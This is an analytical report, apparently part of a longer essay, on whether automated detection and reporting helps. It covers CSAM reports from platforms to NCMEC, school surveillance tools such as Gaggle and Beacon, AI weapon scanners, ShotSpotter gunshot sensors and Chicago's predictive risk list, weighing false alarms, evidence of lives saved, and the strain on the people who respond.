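Amazon's reports better illustrate how searches for rare dangers can produce mostly false alarms. Its AI division sent NCMEC 1.1 million reports after scanning material gathered to train AI systems. None contained enough information for police to act on. When Amazon's staff checked the reports, they found that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed only 4,376, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check what the software finds on the public web before reporting it. The false reports probably took little time from local detectives,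 because they lacked the location NCMEC needs to send a report to a particular force. All 1,549 reports from Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools, also lacked a location.

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that Meta, Amazon and six other companies had significantly improved their reporting. Public criticism seems to have brought this about within months, after years of private requests had failed. The improvement is in the quality of the reports, and it is not yet known whether the police will rescue more children as a result.

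### Reports that nobody may open

Human review affects not only accuracy but also, under American law, whether the police need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution restricts searches by the government but generally not by private companies. If a platform employee has already looked at an image, the police may look at it too without a warrant, but they need one to search further than the company did.

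In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ackerman* that NCMEC counts as a government body or its agent. In 2021 another appeals court held in *Wilson* that investigators needed a warrant to open files that nobody at the platform had opened. Two other appeals courts had allowed police to open such a file if it matched one that the platform's staff had already viewed. In response to this disagreement, NCMEC stopped looking at files that a platform had not marked as reviewed or public, and many police officers now get a warrant before opening them.

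Grossman and colleagues did not hear of any court refusing a warrant, so the main problem is delay. Without a warrant, an officer can't look at an unopened file to see whether it is urgent, so the quick sort that helped the unit in the invented example isn't possible. At the time of the interviews, platforms had to keep the relevant data for only 90 days. A report could take so long to pass from NCMEC to a task force and then to a local force that the platform had deleted the data by the time the warrant arrived.

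Platforms could avoid the problem by having employees look at everything, but the work is distressing and there is a lot of it. One company switched on image-matching software and in 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its moderators for eight months. The government can't simply tell companies what to look for, because if it pressed them too hard, a court might treat them as government agents and throw out their evidence. NCMEC and the police are therefore reluctant even to give platforms written advice on what makes a good report.

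AI-generated images make sorting harder still. The Internet Watch Foundation, a European hotline, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before (Gioino, 2026, *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*). Investigators who receive a new image now have to work out whether it shows a real child who may be in danger.

Europe has stopped much of this scanning. A temporary exemption from EU privacy law, which let platforms search for abuse images voluntarily, expired on 3 April 2026. During an earlier gap that began in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. A fall in reports alone would not show that children were less safe, but researchers could study what the scanning achieves by comparing rescues and arrests before and after the exemption expired.

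### Crying wolf

Platforms have good reason to report material they doubt is illegal. Shelby Grossman, who led the Stanford study, told reporters that a company could be fined for knowingly failing to report an illegal image (*Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline*, The Star, 2024). So platforms send borderline images, including many that police think obviously show adults. An employee at one platform told the Stanford researchers that it was best to over-report, then asked them whether that was right.

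The economist Előd Takáts had already analysed the same incentive in banking in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). Banks must tell the government about transactions they suspect are money laundering, which means moving money to hide its criminal source or to fund crimes such as terrorism. Takáts showed how heavier penalties for failing to report can make the reports worthless.

In his model, a bank checks each transaction and gets an uncertain signal that it is either suspicious or clean. The bank can then report it or stay silent. If the government later discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer. The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever

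chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of reporting.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of a bank's transactions are laundering and its check for laundering is right 90% of the time. A transaction that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks clean has a 0.11% chance. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $100 and the government discovers 10% of unreported laundering. Ignoring the cost of the check, the bank will report suspicious transactions if the fine for failing to report laundering is above $12,000. It will also report those that look clean if the fine is above about $890,000.

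With a fine between those amounts, 8.3% of the reports involve actual laundering, so the government knows where to look. Above $890,000, the bank reports every transaction and the share drops to 1%, the same as if the government picked transactions at random. Every launderer is reported, but the reports no longer help the government identify them. Takáts concluded that as fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started.

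He proposed lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period without fines for banks that report well. Software works against these measures by making reports cheaper. If a report cost $1 instead of $100, a fine of about $8,900 would be enough to make the bank report everything. Lawmakers who want AI companies to report threats of violence would face the same problem if they punished only failures to report.

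American figures fitted the model. Fines on banks and others rose steeply from the mid-1990s, and so did the number of reports. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. In 2005 the agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not they suspected anything. But prosecutors' priorities may also have changed, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from a national trend.

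Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the additional reports were not all poor. This suggests that regulators can press for more reports without ruining their quality. The finding is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps when banks report too little. In the Netherlands, where regulators and banks worked together more informally, the number of reports fell and their quality improved.

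Takáts also assumed that a bank could not tell the government how suspicious a transaction was. A platform can label a report as urgent or as a probable joke, which should preserve some of that information even when it reports everything. But platforms can overuse the urgent label too. Officers told the Stanford researchers that they set aside all other work for a report marked high priority, then often found a case of blackmail by someone in West Africa whom they could not arrest. Some thought platforms used the label so that the police would be blamed if a child came to harm.

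### When more people must report

People can flood a reporting system without any software. In 2011 prosecutors charged Jerry Sandusky, a former Pennsylvania State University football coach, with sexually abusing boys. Years earlier, an assistant had told a supervisor that he had seen Sandusky assault a boy in the shower, but the report never left the university. The Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017) explains that Pennsylvania's new laws tried to prevent this by requiring witnesses to report directly to the authorities instead of through intermediaries.

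That was a sensible response to a warning that had not been passed on. But the state also required many more professions to report, widened the definition of abuse and increased the penalties for failing to report. Soon after the changes took effect in 2015, so many people rang the state hotline that some calls went unanswered. ProPublica found that unfounded reports overwhelmed child protection agencies, drew in tens of thousands of innocent parents and disproportionately affected poor families of colour. It found no proof that the reforms had prevented abuse.

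From 2015 to 2019, agencies investigated about 42,000 children in Pennsylvania as possible victims of sexual abuse, the crime behind the reforms. That was 42% more than in the previous five years, but the number of cases they substantiated, meaning they found enough evidence to confirm the allegation, did not rise. Teachers and other school staff made more reports of abuse and neglect than any other profession, but agencies substantiated the smallest share of theirs, according to Taylor English's *Pennsylvania's Mandated Reporter Law Increased Reports But Not Detection*. School staff who forward software alerts would add to the reports that agencies already confirm least often.

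An unsubstantiated report may still be true, because an overworked investigator can miss evidence of real abuse. A visit may also lead a family to accept help even if nobody confirms the allegation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Protecting kids* describes a state audit that found mass reporting without the money or staff to handle it, and warns that overburdened caseworkers may miss children who are being abused. The number of confirmed cases may therefore have stayed flat because nearly all the extra reports were wrong, or because nobody had time to identify the real victims among them.

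Nationally, agencies substantiated 17% of reports of child abuse in 2020, according to *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias*. A comparison of American states found no overall relationship between their reporting laws and the likelihood that an agency would substantiate a report, though the results varied with the child's race and the type of abuse. So wider duties to report do not always lower the share of real cases as much as Pennsylvania's seem to have done. But even if that share stays the same, agencies need twice as many investigators when reports double.

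## Has AI monitoring made schools safer?

Software monitors the school devices of almost half of American schoolchildren for signs of suicide or self-harm, according to Reason (2024), citing a *New York Times* investigation. Alerts have helped counsellors reach pupils but have also led police to arrest or handcuff children, according to accounts from counsellors and parents. The effect on deaths and injuries is harder to judge because schools rarely record what happens after an alert and the companies mostly publish counts of their own alerts.

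### From a pupil's laptop to an adult

Gaggle's software scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how Gaggle handles possible warnings in Vancouver, Washington. When the software detects possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at Gaggle. If the reviewer thinks the problem could be serious, the company alerts the school, and telephones school officials when the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

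Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives totals for most of these stages in the 2024–25 school year.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items a person reviewed | 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| Incidents sent to districts | 482,203 | 5.5% |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 5.6% |

If each incident involved one item, reviewers dismissed about 17 of every 18 items the software gave them. Without the reviewers, schools would have had more items than they could handle. But Cai reports that critics question the quality of the reviews, saying Gaggle expects low-paid contract reviewers to process hundreds of incidents an hour. A reviewer processing 200 an hour would have 18 seconds to judge whether each one was serious or a joke.

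In 2021 GoGuardian offered round-the-clock human review of Beacon's most urgent alerts as an optional extra. Lightspeed Alert, a rival product, can prompt a response within minutes. For *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) interviewed a pupil journalist at a Florida school that was testing the product. She had learned that two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it, and that someone took them away about five minutes later.

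O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 companies they studied monitor pupils around the clock, including at night, when schools are empty. In Vancouver, the district's emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night. Gaggle let anyone with the link open the screenshots without a password so that these contacts could respond quickly. The district accidentally gave reporters the links, exposing almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents about subjects such as depression, heartbreak and eating disorders. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours.

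Districts that use Beacon often rely on the police after hours, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* reports that Angel Cholka, a mother in Neosho, Missouri, woke before dawn to a police torch shining through her window. An officer wanted to check on her 16-year-old daughter. Cholka had not known that software was tracking what the girl typed.

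### What the alerts were about

Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis that Lurye reports. More than 200 of the alerts came from homework. Gaggle flagged one pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and flagged a photography class's pictures for suspected nudity. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

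About 400 alerts therefore seemed to deserve attention, and Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A third is a far higher success rate than would be expected for rare dangers, but the officials counted any real problem as a success, including problems much less serious than a threat to life.

The public knows these figures only because reporters requested the records. The companies keep their false alarm rates private, and the district resisted pupils who sought more information. In July 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees for breaking the state's open records law (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The district had paid $162,000 for its Gaggle contract (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring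 software Gaggle*). It let the contract lapse in 2025 and moved to another company's product without a board vote. The pupils' main claim, that the searches were unconstitutional, is still before the court.

In a single year, monitoring software flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, about 10% of the district. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction. One of them, Bryn Foster, had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. The free version of another product, Bark, has produced hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 in New Franklin, Missouri. That district has about 400 pupils, which works out to at least 500 alerts per pupil.

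Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 pupils, but its school safety programme received about 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Vancouver's annual rate per pupil is roughly 80 times as high. That gap is surely too large to reflect a difference in danger alone. The two districts probably counted different things, and Polk's safety officers may have received only the most serious alerts.

The Polk alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. They were ordered under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities require a mental health examination of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. The hospitalisations may have saved some children's lives, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. Nobody can tell whether 72 hospitalisations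 is a good result without knowing how the children fared afterwards and what else the district could have offered them.

In Tennessee, adults acted on an alert before properly assessing it. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged her reply, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

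A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". A teacher who overheard the remark might also have had to report it, but would have heard the teasing before it.

### Pupils whom nobody had noticed

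Tracy Clements, then the director of counselling in Neosho, did not want the Beacon software. When offered a test version, she said she had real work to do. Within weeks it alerted her that a pupil had searched for how much of a medicine would kill a person. She could not reach the parents by phone, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. She arranged help and cried all the way home.

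That case is hard to dismiss, because the pupil had typed into a search engine something they had apparently told no adult, and Clements reached them in time. She told The Pitch that Beacon often picked up sociable, successful pupils who hid their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google". A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often do not know their child is struggling. Another counsellor there, Chele Pierce, found even less serious alerts useful because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she did not know.

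Some pupils have used the monitoring to ask for help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that staff would read them. Others have tried to avoid it. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor who praised Gaggle for catching self-harm also said pupils find a way round it once they know it has flagged them.

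Monitoring can also harm pupils who were never in danger. Vancouver's files potentially revealed to school officials that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle in 2021, and most of its staff found it helpful. But an alert about self-harm reportedly revealed one pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. Another pupil, unaware that the school was testing Gaggle, had written something private for a teacher who promised confidentiality. In 2023 the school board voted to stop using Gaggle, partly because it feared damaging pupils' trust in adults.

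### How many lives?

Gaggle reports that it helped to save 1,088 pupils' lives in 2024–25. It claimed 722 for 2018–19, which THE Journal's *Online Student Monitoring Platform Prevents Suicides* (2019) describes as pupils who were "actively planning or attempting" suicide, so the newer figure probably counts similar cases. GoGuardian's claim to have prevented 18,623 pupils from coming to physical harm has an even weaker basis. According to a footnote in its September 2025 announcement, this is the number of pupils at risk about whom Beacon notified schools between March 2020 and July 2024.

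Most people who think about suicide, or even plan it, do not die by it. Suppose software flags 100 pupils who are planning suicide, and all of them are alive a year later. If 97 would have survived without the software, because a friend intervened or the crisis passed, it saved at most three. Estimating how many would have survived anyway requires looking at similar pupils whom no software flagged.

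A rough check suggests that the companies' counts are too high. Gaggle monitors about six million pupils, so 1,088 lives saved a year is about 18 per 100,000. In 2021, when the national rate peaked, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded about 11 suicides per 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24. If Gaggle's count were right, the suicide rate among its pupils would have been well above the national rate without its monitoring, even excluding those it failed to save. In Montana, where Gaggle covers nearly 30,000 pupils, its submission to the Montana Legislature (2026) lists 17 lives saved in one school year, or 57 per 100,000. Montana's suicide rate is high, but 57 is about five times the national figure for young people.

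The companies' most striking example is Neosho, a school district that had eight suicides in the four years before it adopted Beacon and none in the four years after. GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools* puts the earlier rate at almost 30 times the national average. But the district has nearly 5,000 pupils, according to GoGuardian's *From Crisis to Care* (2024), so two suicides a year is about 40 per 100,000, or about four times the national rate for people aged 10 to 24.

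At that national rate, a district of Neosho's size would average about two suicides in four years, and would have none in about one four-year period out of nine. Neosho's real chance of having none is higher, because many of its pupils are young children, who rarely die by suicide. Districts tend to look for a remedy after an unusually bad period, and the next few years are usually better whatever they buy. Neosho had also set up a community task force, taught coping skills and introduced a tip line. Clements, who now works for GoGuardian, does not give Beacon all the credit.

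The national suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 also fell between 2021 and 2024, according to the Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining*. So a district that bought monitoring software in 2021 had a good chance of seeing an improvement even if the software did nothing.

### What comparisons have found

In 2023 the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from these products. Nobody had comprehensively studied how they affected suicide prevention. In a 2024 essay for Time, RAND researchers added that no study had counted the at-risk pupils the software missed. Researchers also had no record of how schools and police responded to alerts, or whether the pupils then received care.

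A later preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (April 2025), did measure suicide. It compared youth suicide rates in 65 American counties with sustained use of Beacon and in 1,236 other counties. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the rate changed in each group, on the assumption that national trends affect both equally. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for population and region.

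This is much better evidence than a count of alerts, but it doesn't show that Beacon caused the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. Districts that buy monitoring software may also take mental health seriously and hire counsellors. The analysis looks only at sustained use, so it leaves out places that gave up on the product, perhaps because they lacked the staff to respond. GoGuardian also wrote "We analyzed" in its announcement of the results, so the company may have been involved in the analysis.

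The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. County figures include young people who have left school or attend one without Beacon. If half of a county's young people attended schools with Beacon, the software would have to prevent more than half of the suicides among those students to lower the county's rate by 26%. Few suicide prevention measures come close to that.

Researchers could run a stronger test by giving the software to some districts a year before others, in random order. At 11 suicides per 100,000, they would need about 1.8 million pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 26% fall within that year, and somewhat more because pupils in the same district have a lot in common. No single district is large enough for this, but Gaggle alone covers enough pupils. The trial could be smaller if researchers measured hospital visits for self-harm, which are far more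 common than deaths.

There appears to be no comparable study of school violence, or of whether monitored pupils become more or less likely to ask an adult for help. RAND advised districts to track what happens to pupils after each alert, according to K-12 Dive. But officials in Owasso told Bryan and Lurye that they do not measure how well Gaggle works, though they believe it has saved lives.

### Guns, knives and a clarinet

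Even less evidence supports AI weapon detection. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well the commercial systems work in schools or anywhere else. Companies such as ZeroEyes and Omnilert use software to label the objects in each frame of camera footage. ZeroEyes sends images of apparent guns to a remote centre, where a person confirms or rejects them before the system alerts the police. This reportedly takes less than five seconds, so the reviewer has little time to question the software's result.

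Human reviewers can catch false alarms, but they cannot help when the software misses a weapon. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old pupil and then himself. Omnilert's system was running, but the gun was never in view of a camera that the software was monitoring, so no image reached a reviewer. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every suitable camera. Even then, the software can detect a gun only once the attacker takes it out, and the Antioch attacker fired all ten of his shots in 17 seconds.

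The attacker had a history of violence and threats, and the school had recently suspended him for threatening another pupil with a box cutter. The decision to let him return was a failure of assessment or action that better cameras would not have prevented.

In 2022, a pupil in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through entrance scanners made by Evolv, and later attacked a classmate with it. The scanners use electromagnetic fields and AI to look for concealed weapons, and staff are supposed to check anyone the machine flags. The scanner missed the knife, so staff had no prompt to search him. The Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused Evolv of deceptive claims. In a 2024 settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The Utica district replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors.

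A false alarm gives a human reviewer an alert to check. In Florida in 2025, ZeroEyes' software mistook a pupil's clarinet for a rifle. A reviewer checked the image but still sent the alert, and the school went into lockdown. In the Baltimore crisp packet case, the district's safety team reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it. The principal did not know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines AI incidents involving children, classes the Baltimore case as a loss of freedom because the boy was not physically injured, so a study that counted only injuries would miss it.

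The systems do find some weapons. An Evolv scanner helped catch a pupil with a loaded gun in his backpack, and ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, though that total includes fakes. Schools need to know how many of these weapons a cheaper method would have found. A metal detector costs between a few hundred dollars and $10,000, while a typical Evolv sensor can cost tens of thousands. Gwinnett County in Georgia is reportedly spending about $20 million on Evolv's system.

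### Who was there to respond?

Vancouver's latest Gaggle contract costs $328,036 for three years, or about $109,000 a year, which Bryan and Lurye compare to the cost of one extra counsellor. That counsellor could not read everything that some 22,000 pupils write, but could spend an hour with a frightened child, which the software can't do. The Vancouver counsellor who spoke to Bryan and Lurye received only three or four alerts a month, and the district contacted parents immediately in about half of those cases. With that workload, monitoring can plausibly supplement what counsellors already do.

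Many schools have no such person to spare. According to GoGuardian's own announcement, over half of American public schools report too few mental health staff or too little money for them. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes administrators turning to the software because of such shortages. But the software improves detection, the step that needs the fewest counsellors. RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention "if you don't have the right number of mental health counselors".

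Schools without enough mental health staff often pass alerts to police officers, who lack the training to handle them, according to the digital rights group EFF's summary of RAND's research. The psychologist Keith Herman told The Pitch that rural Missouri often has too few therapists to take the pupils schools identify. Gaggle also sells remote therapy, which adds capacity to respond, but only in about 70 districts, compared with roughly 1,500 for its monitoring. Some of the other districts presumably have their own therapists. None of these accounts shows a school dismissing counsellors to pay for software.

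The Owasso school district has used Gaggle's monitoring software since 2016. In the 2023–24 school year, the software sent its schools nearly 1,000 alerts, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide that school year after relentless bullying. Some families had reported sexual harassment, much of it homophobic bullying, directly to the schools, and federal investigators later found that the district had responded to those reports with "deliberate indifference."

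## Has AI detection improved police work?

Police forces have officers on duty around the clock to respond to danger, while a school that receives an alert at midnight may have nobody to send, so better detection ought to help police more than schools. Forces use software to detect events such as gunfire, to rank people by how likely they are to be involved in violence, and to look for misconduct among their own officers. The best evidence is on gunfire detection.

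### How a city listens for gunshots

ShotSpotter, the leading gunshot detection system, uses about 20 acoustic sensors per square mile, fixed to buildings and streetlights. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and compares the sensors' readings to locate them. A company reviewer then listens to the recording and either rejects it or alerts the police. The company promises this will take less than a minute on average.

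The argument for gunshot sensors is that people often don't report gunfire, or report it inaccurately. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, cite a study of Washington and Oakland in which only 12% of the gunfire incidents that sensors detected led to an emergency call. Some detections may have been fireworks or other noises, so the share of real gunfire that people report could be higher. In their own pilot study, callers gave locations that were on average 434 feet from those the sensors calculated.

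The sensors also miss shootings. Type Investigations (2024) obtained Chicago police records of every shooting with a victim from January 2023 to August 2024. Of the shootings in the area the sensors covered, 41% produced no alert.

### What changed in Kansas City and Chicago

Piza and colleagues believe their study of the technology is the largest. It follows Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago to the end of 2019. Kansas City installed sensors over 3.5 square miles in 2012 and kept the same area throughout. Chicago started with about three square miles the same year and expanded in stages to some 60% of the city by May 2018.

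The researchers estimated what would have happened without the sensors by using streets elsewhere in the same city. They weighted those streets so that together they matched the covered area's earlier record of shootings, arrests and other crime, as well as its poverty and other characteristics. They used a similar method to compare individual shootings. This approach is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison but weaker than a randomised trial, because the police chose where to put the sensors. Anything else that changed in those districts at the same time could look like an effect of the technology.

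| Outcome | Kansas City | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the last 500 metres to gunfire with no known victim | 267 seconds after an alert, 391 after a call | 139 seconds after an alert, 149 after a call |
| Ballistic evidence collected | 30% more than expected | No data |
| Guns recovered | 11% more than expected, on the border of significance | Up in three phases of installation, down in one, no clear change in six |
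| Shootings solved | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Fatal shootings | 107, with 108 expected | About 16 more than expected per phase |
| Non-fatal shootings | 389, with 395 expected | About 78 more than expected per phase |

The researchers measured response times using satellite tracking of patrol cars, starting when a car came within 500 metres of the scene. The figures therefore include time officers saved by not having to search for the right spot, but not time saved because an alert arrived before a call. Officers saved about two minutes in Kansas City and ten seconds in Chicago. The Kansas City tracking data included too few shootings with victims to say much about them. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, published by SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, cites Chicago police data in which officers reached gun violence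 about 2.4 minutes sooner when only the sensors had reported it than when only a caller had.

In Kansas City, ballistic evidence means material entered in a national database that can link cartridge cases from different crimes. The 30% increase is encouraging, but evidence rose just as much in the streets around the covered area. Piza and colleagues interpret this as the benefit spreading, but the police may have begun collecting more casings in that part of the city for some other reason. The researchers found no significant increase in evidence from Kansas City shootings with victims, so the additional casings probably came mostly from gunfire that hit nobody. In Chicago, the odds of recovering a gun after a fatal shooting were 45% higher in covered areas, but there was no such difference for non-fatal shootings.

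None of this led the police to solve significantly more shootings. The Kansas City result for killings is uncertain because it rests on only 109 cases in the covered area. The data are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of solving a case to odds two and a half times as high. Chicago had more than 9,000 non-fatal shootings in covered areas, enough to rule out an increase of more than about a fifth in the odds of solving one.

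The number of people shot did not fall either. Residents of the covered part of Kansas City made 22% fewer calls about gunfire, which could mean that there was less gunfire or that people expected the sensors to report it. The number of shootings with victims there barely differed from the estimate. In Chicago it was higher than expected, because of increases in a minority of the installation phases. The microphones seem unlikely to have caused the extra shootings. More plausibly, violence was rising in those districts for reasons the matching didn't capture, but the result doesn't support the idea that the sensors deter people from shooting.

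A gunshot sensor alert gives police the location of a shot but doesn't identify the shooter. The shooter has often left by the time a patrol car arrives, and detectives still need a witness who will talk, which a caller might be. In an early St Louis evaluation that Piza and colleagues review, about 2% of sensor alerts led to ballistic evidence, compared with 17% of calls about gunfire across the city. People may be more likely to call about shots that are close or obviously real, which would explain part of the gap.

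The sensors might still save people who have already been shot. In a study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, police drove victims to hospital themselves in 36% of the shootings that sensors reported, compared with 4% of those reported by phone. Police and ambulances also reached the sensor-reported shootings sooner, but there was no significant difference in deaths. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) used new data on fatality rates to argue that ShotSpotter helps victims get first aid quickly, and that the debate had focused too much on solving crime. This is the most promising argument for the technology, because first aid depends on reaching the right place quickly and not on identifying the gunman.

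### The calls that had to wait

Responding faster to gunfire takes officers away from other calls. In a partly randomised experiment in Philadelphia, researchers assigned gunshot sensors to 17 surveillance camera sites and left 17 others without them. Over eight months, police responses to gunshot incidents rose by 259% around the sensors, but confirmed shootings did not increase significantly. The sensors came from a different company than ShotSpotter, which uses human reviewers and might have caused fewer wasted trips.

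Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how ShotSpotter's gunshot sensors affected the police response to the most urgent emergency calls from the public in Chicago. Twelve of the city's 22 police districts received the sensors at different times in 2017 and 2018, so the researchers could compare response times in districts that had them with those in districts that did not. After the sensors arrived, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to such a call, and officers arrived 13% later, a delay of roughly two minutes. The chance that the call ended in an arrest fell by 9%.

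Responding to the sensors' alerts took about 75 officer-hours a day, according to an earlier draft by Topper and Ferrazares (2024). The sensors generated about 70 dispatches a day, each taking around 20 minutes at the scene and usually involving more than one officer. Dispatch times rose by 14% on days when a district had relatively many officers on duty and by 27% when it had relatively few. Each additional alert in a district added about six seconds to the average wait for a dispatch that day. Gun arrests, solved gun crimes and the number of gun victims did not change significantly across the city.

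Officers did not record an arrival time for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch estimate is more reliable than the arrival estimate. The pattern would also be expected when calls are already waiting for officers. ShotSpotter alerts had the same priority as the most urgent emergency calls and went to the same officers, so each alert could delay help for someone who had called about a burglary in progress or a violent partner.

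Chicago turned the sensors off in September 2024, which allowed researchers to measure the effect of removing them. The University of Chicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that officers then reached the most urgent calls unrelated to gunfire 4.2 minutes sooner in areas that had lost the sensors. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that the chair of the city council's public safety committee planned to challenge the method, and SoundThinking says the analysis compares areas that are too different. The improvement is about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were installed, so something else probably contributed.

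VerBruggen (2025), who is broadly sympathetic to ShotSpotter, thinks its value depends on whether a police department has enough officers to answer the alerts and can process ballistic evidence quickly. The results support that view. A department that meets both conditions might get some benefit from the sensors, but Chicago spent an estimated $8.8 million to $12.3 million a year on a system that sent more alerts to officers who were already too busy.

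### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to help the police send their limited number of officers to the people most likely to shoot or be shot. A computer model scored people on their past arrests, the times they had been victims of crime and their affiliations. The police were supposed to use the scores to decide whom to approach with warnings or offers of help.

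Jessica Saunders and two colleagues at RAND evaluated a 2013 pilot of the list, which then contained 426 people. The department sent the names to local commanders for preventive action but gave them little practical guidance on what to do and rarely followed up. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because some officers had used the list to look for suspects in unsolved cases.

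At least some officers seem to have treated a tool meant to protect people as a list of suspects. The scores were also poor at identifying future victims. Fewer than 1% of the people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list. The programme could still have prevented murders by stopping people on the list from killing, but the researchers found no effect on the city's murder rate.

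Even with a better model, commanders would still not have known what to do with the names. Piza and colleagues recount that Chicago's inspector general later criticised the programme for relying too heavily on arrest records, including arrests that were for non-violent offences or never led to a conviction. Civil rights groups also objected that it disproportionately targeted communities of colour. The police ended it in 2020.

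Police chiefs can fairly reply that they need some way to choose, because no force can visit everyone who has been arrested with a gun or accused of beating a partner. Without a ranking, the choice may depend on which names officers remember. A score at least applies the same criteria to every case, and someone can check it later. But a ranking only directs resources if officers follow it. Topper and Ferrazares cite research on software that predicted where crime would happen in Chicago but changed patrols in only two districts. Officers who follow a ranking also need something useful to do on arrival, such as offering a place on a programme that works or enforcing a court order.

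It is hard to tell whether newer British systems do better. All 43 forces in England and Wales signed up in 2023 to a national standard for publishing details of their algorithms. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that Anna Cardoso of the campaign group Liberty told the London Assembly in December 2026 that very few forces use it. That June, the Home Office had launched PoliceAI, a £75 million, three-year national programme to test and introduce such tools. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) credits phone analysis with helping to bring stalkers to justice, but examining a suspect's phone is a different task from deciding which of many suspects is most dangerous. Outsiders cannot repeat RAND's Chicago comparison unless forces publish what their systems predicted and what officers did next.

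### Software that watches the police

Many American police departments use early-warning systems to look for officers at risk of serious misconduct. A traditional system counts events such as complaints and uses of force, and alerts a supervisor when an officer passes a fixed threshold. The supervisor is then supposed to step in with advice, retraining or a change of duties before anyone gets hurt.

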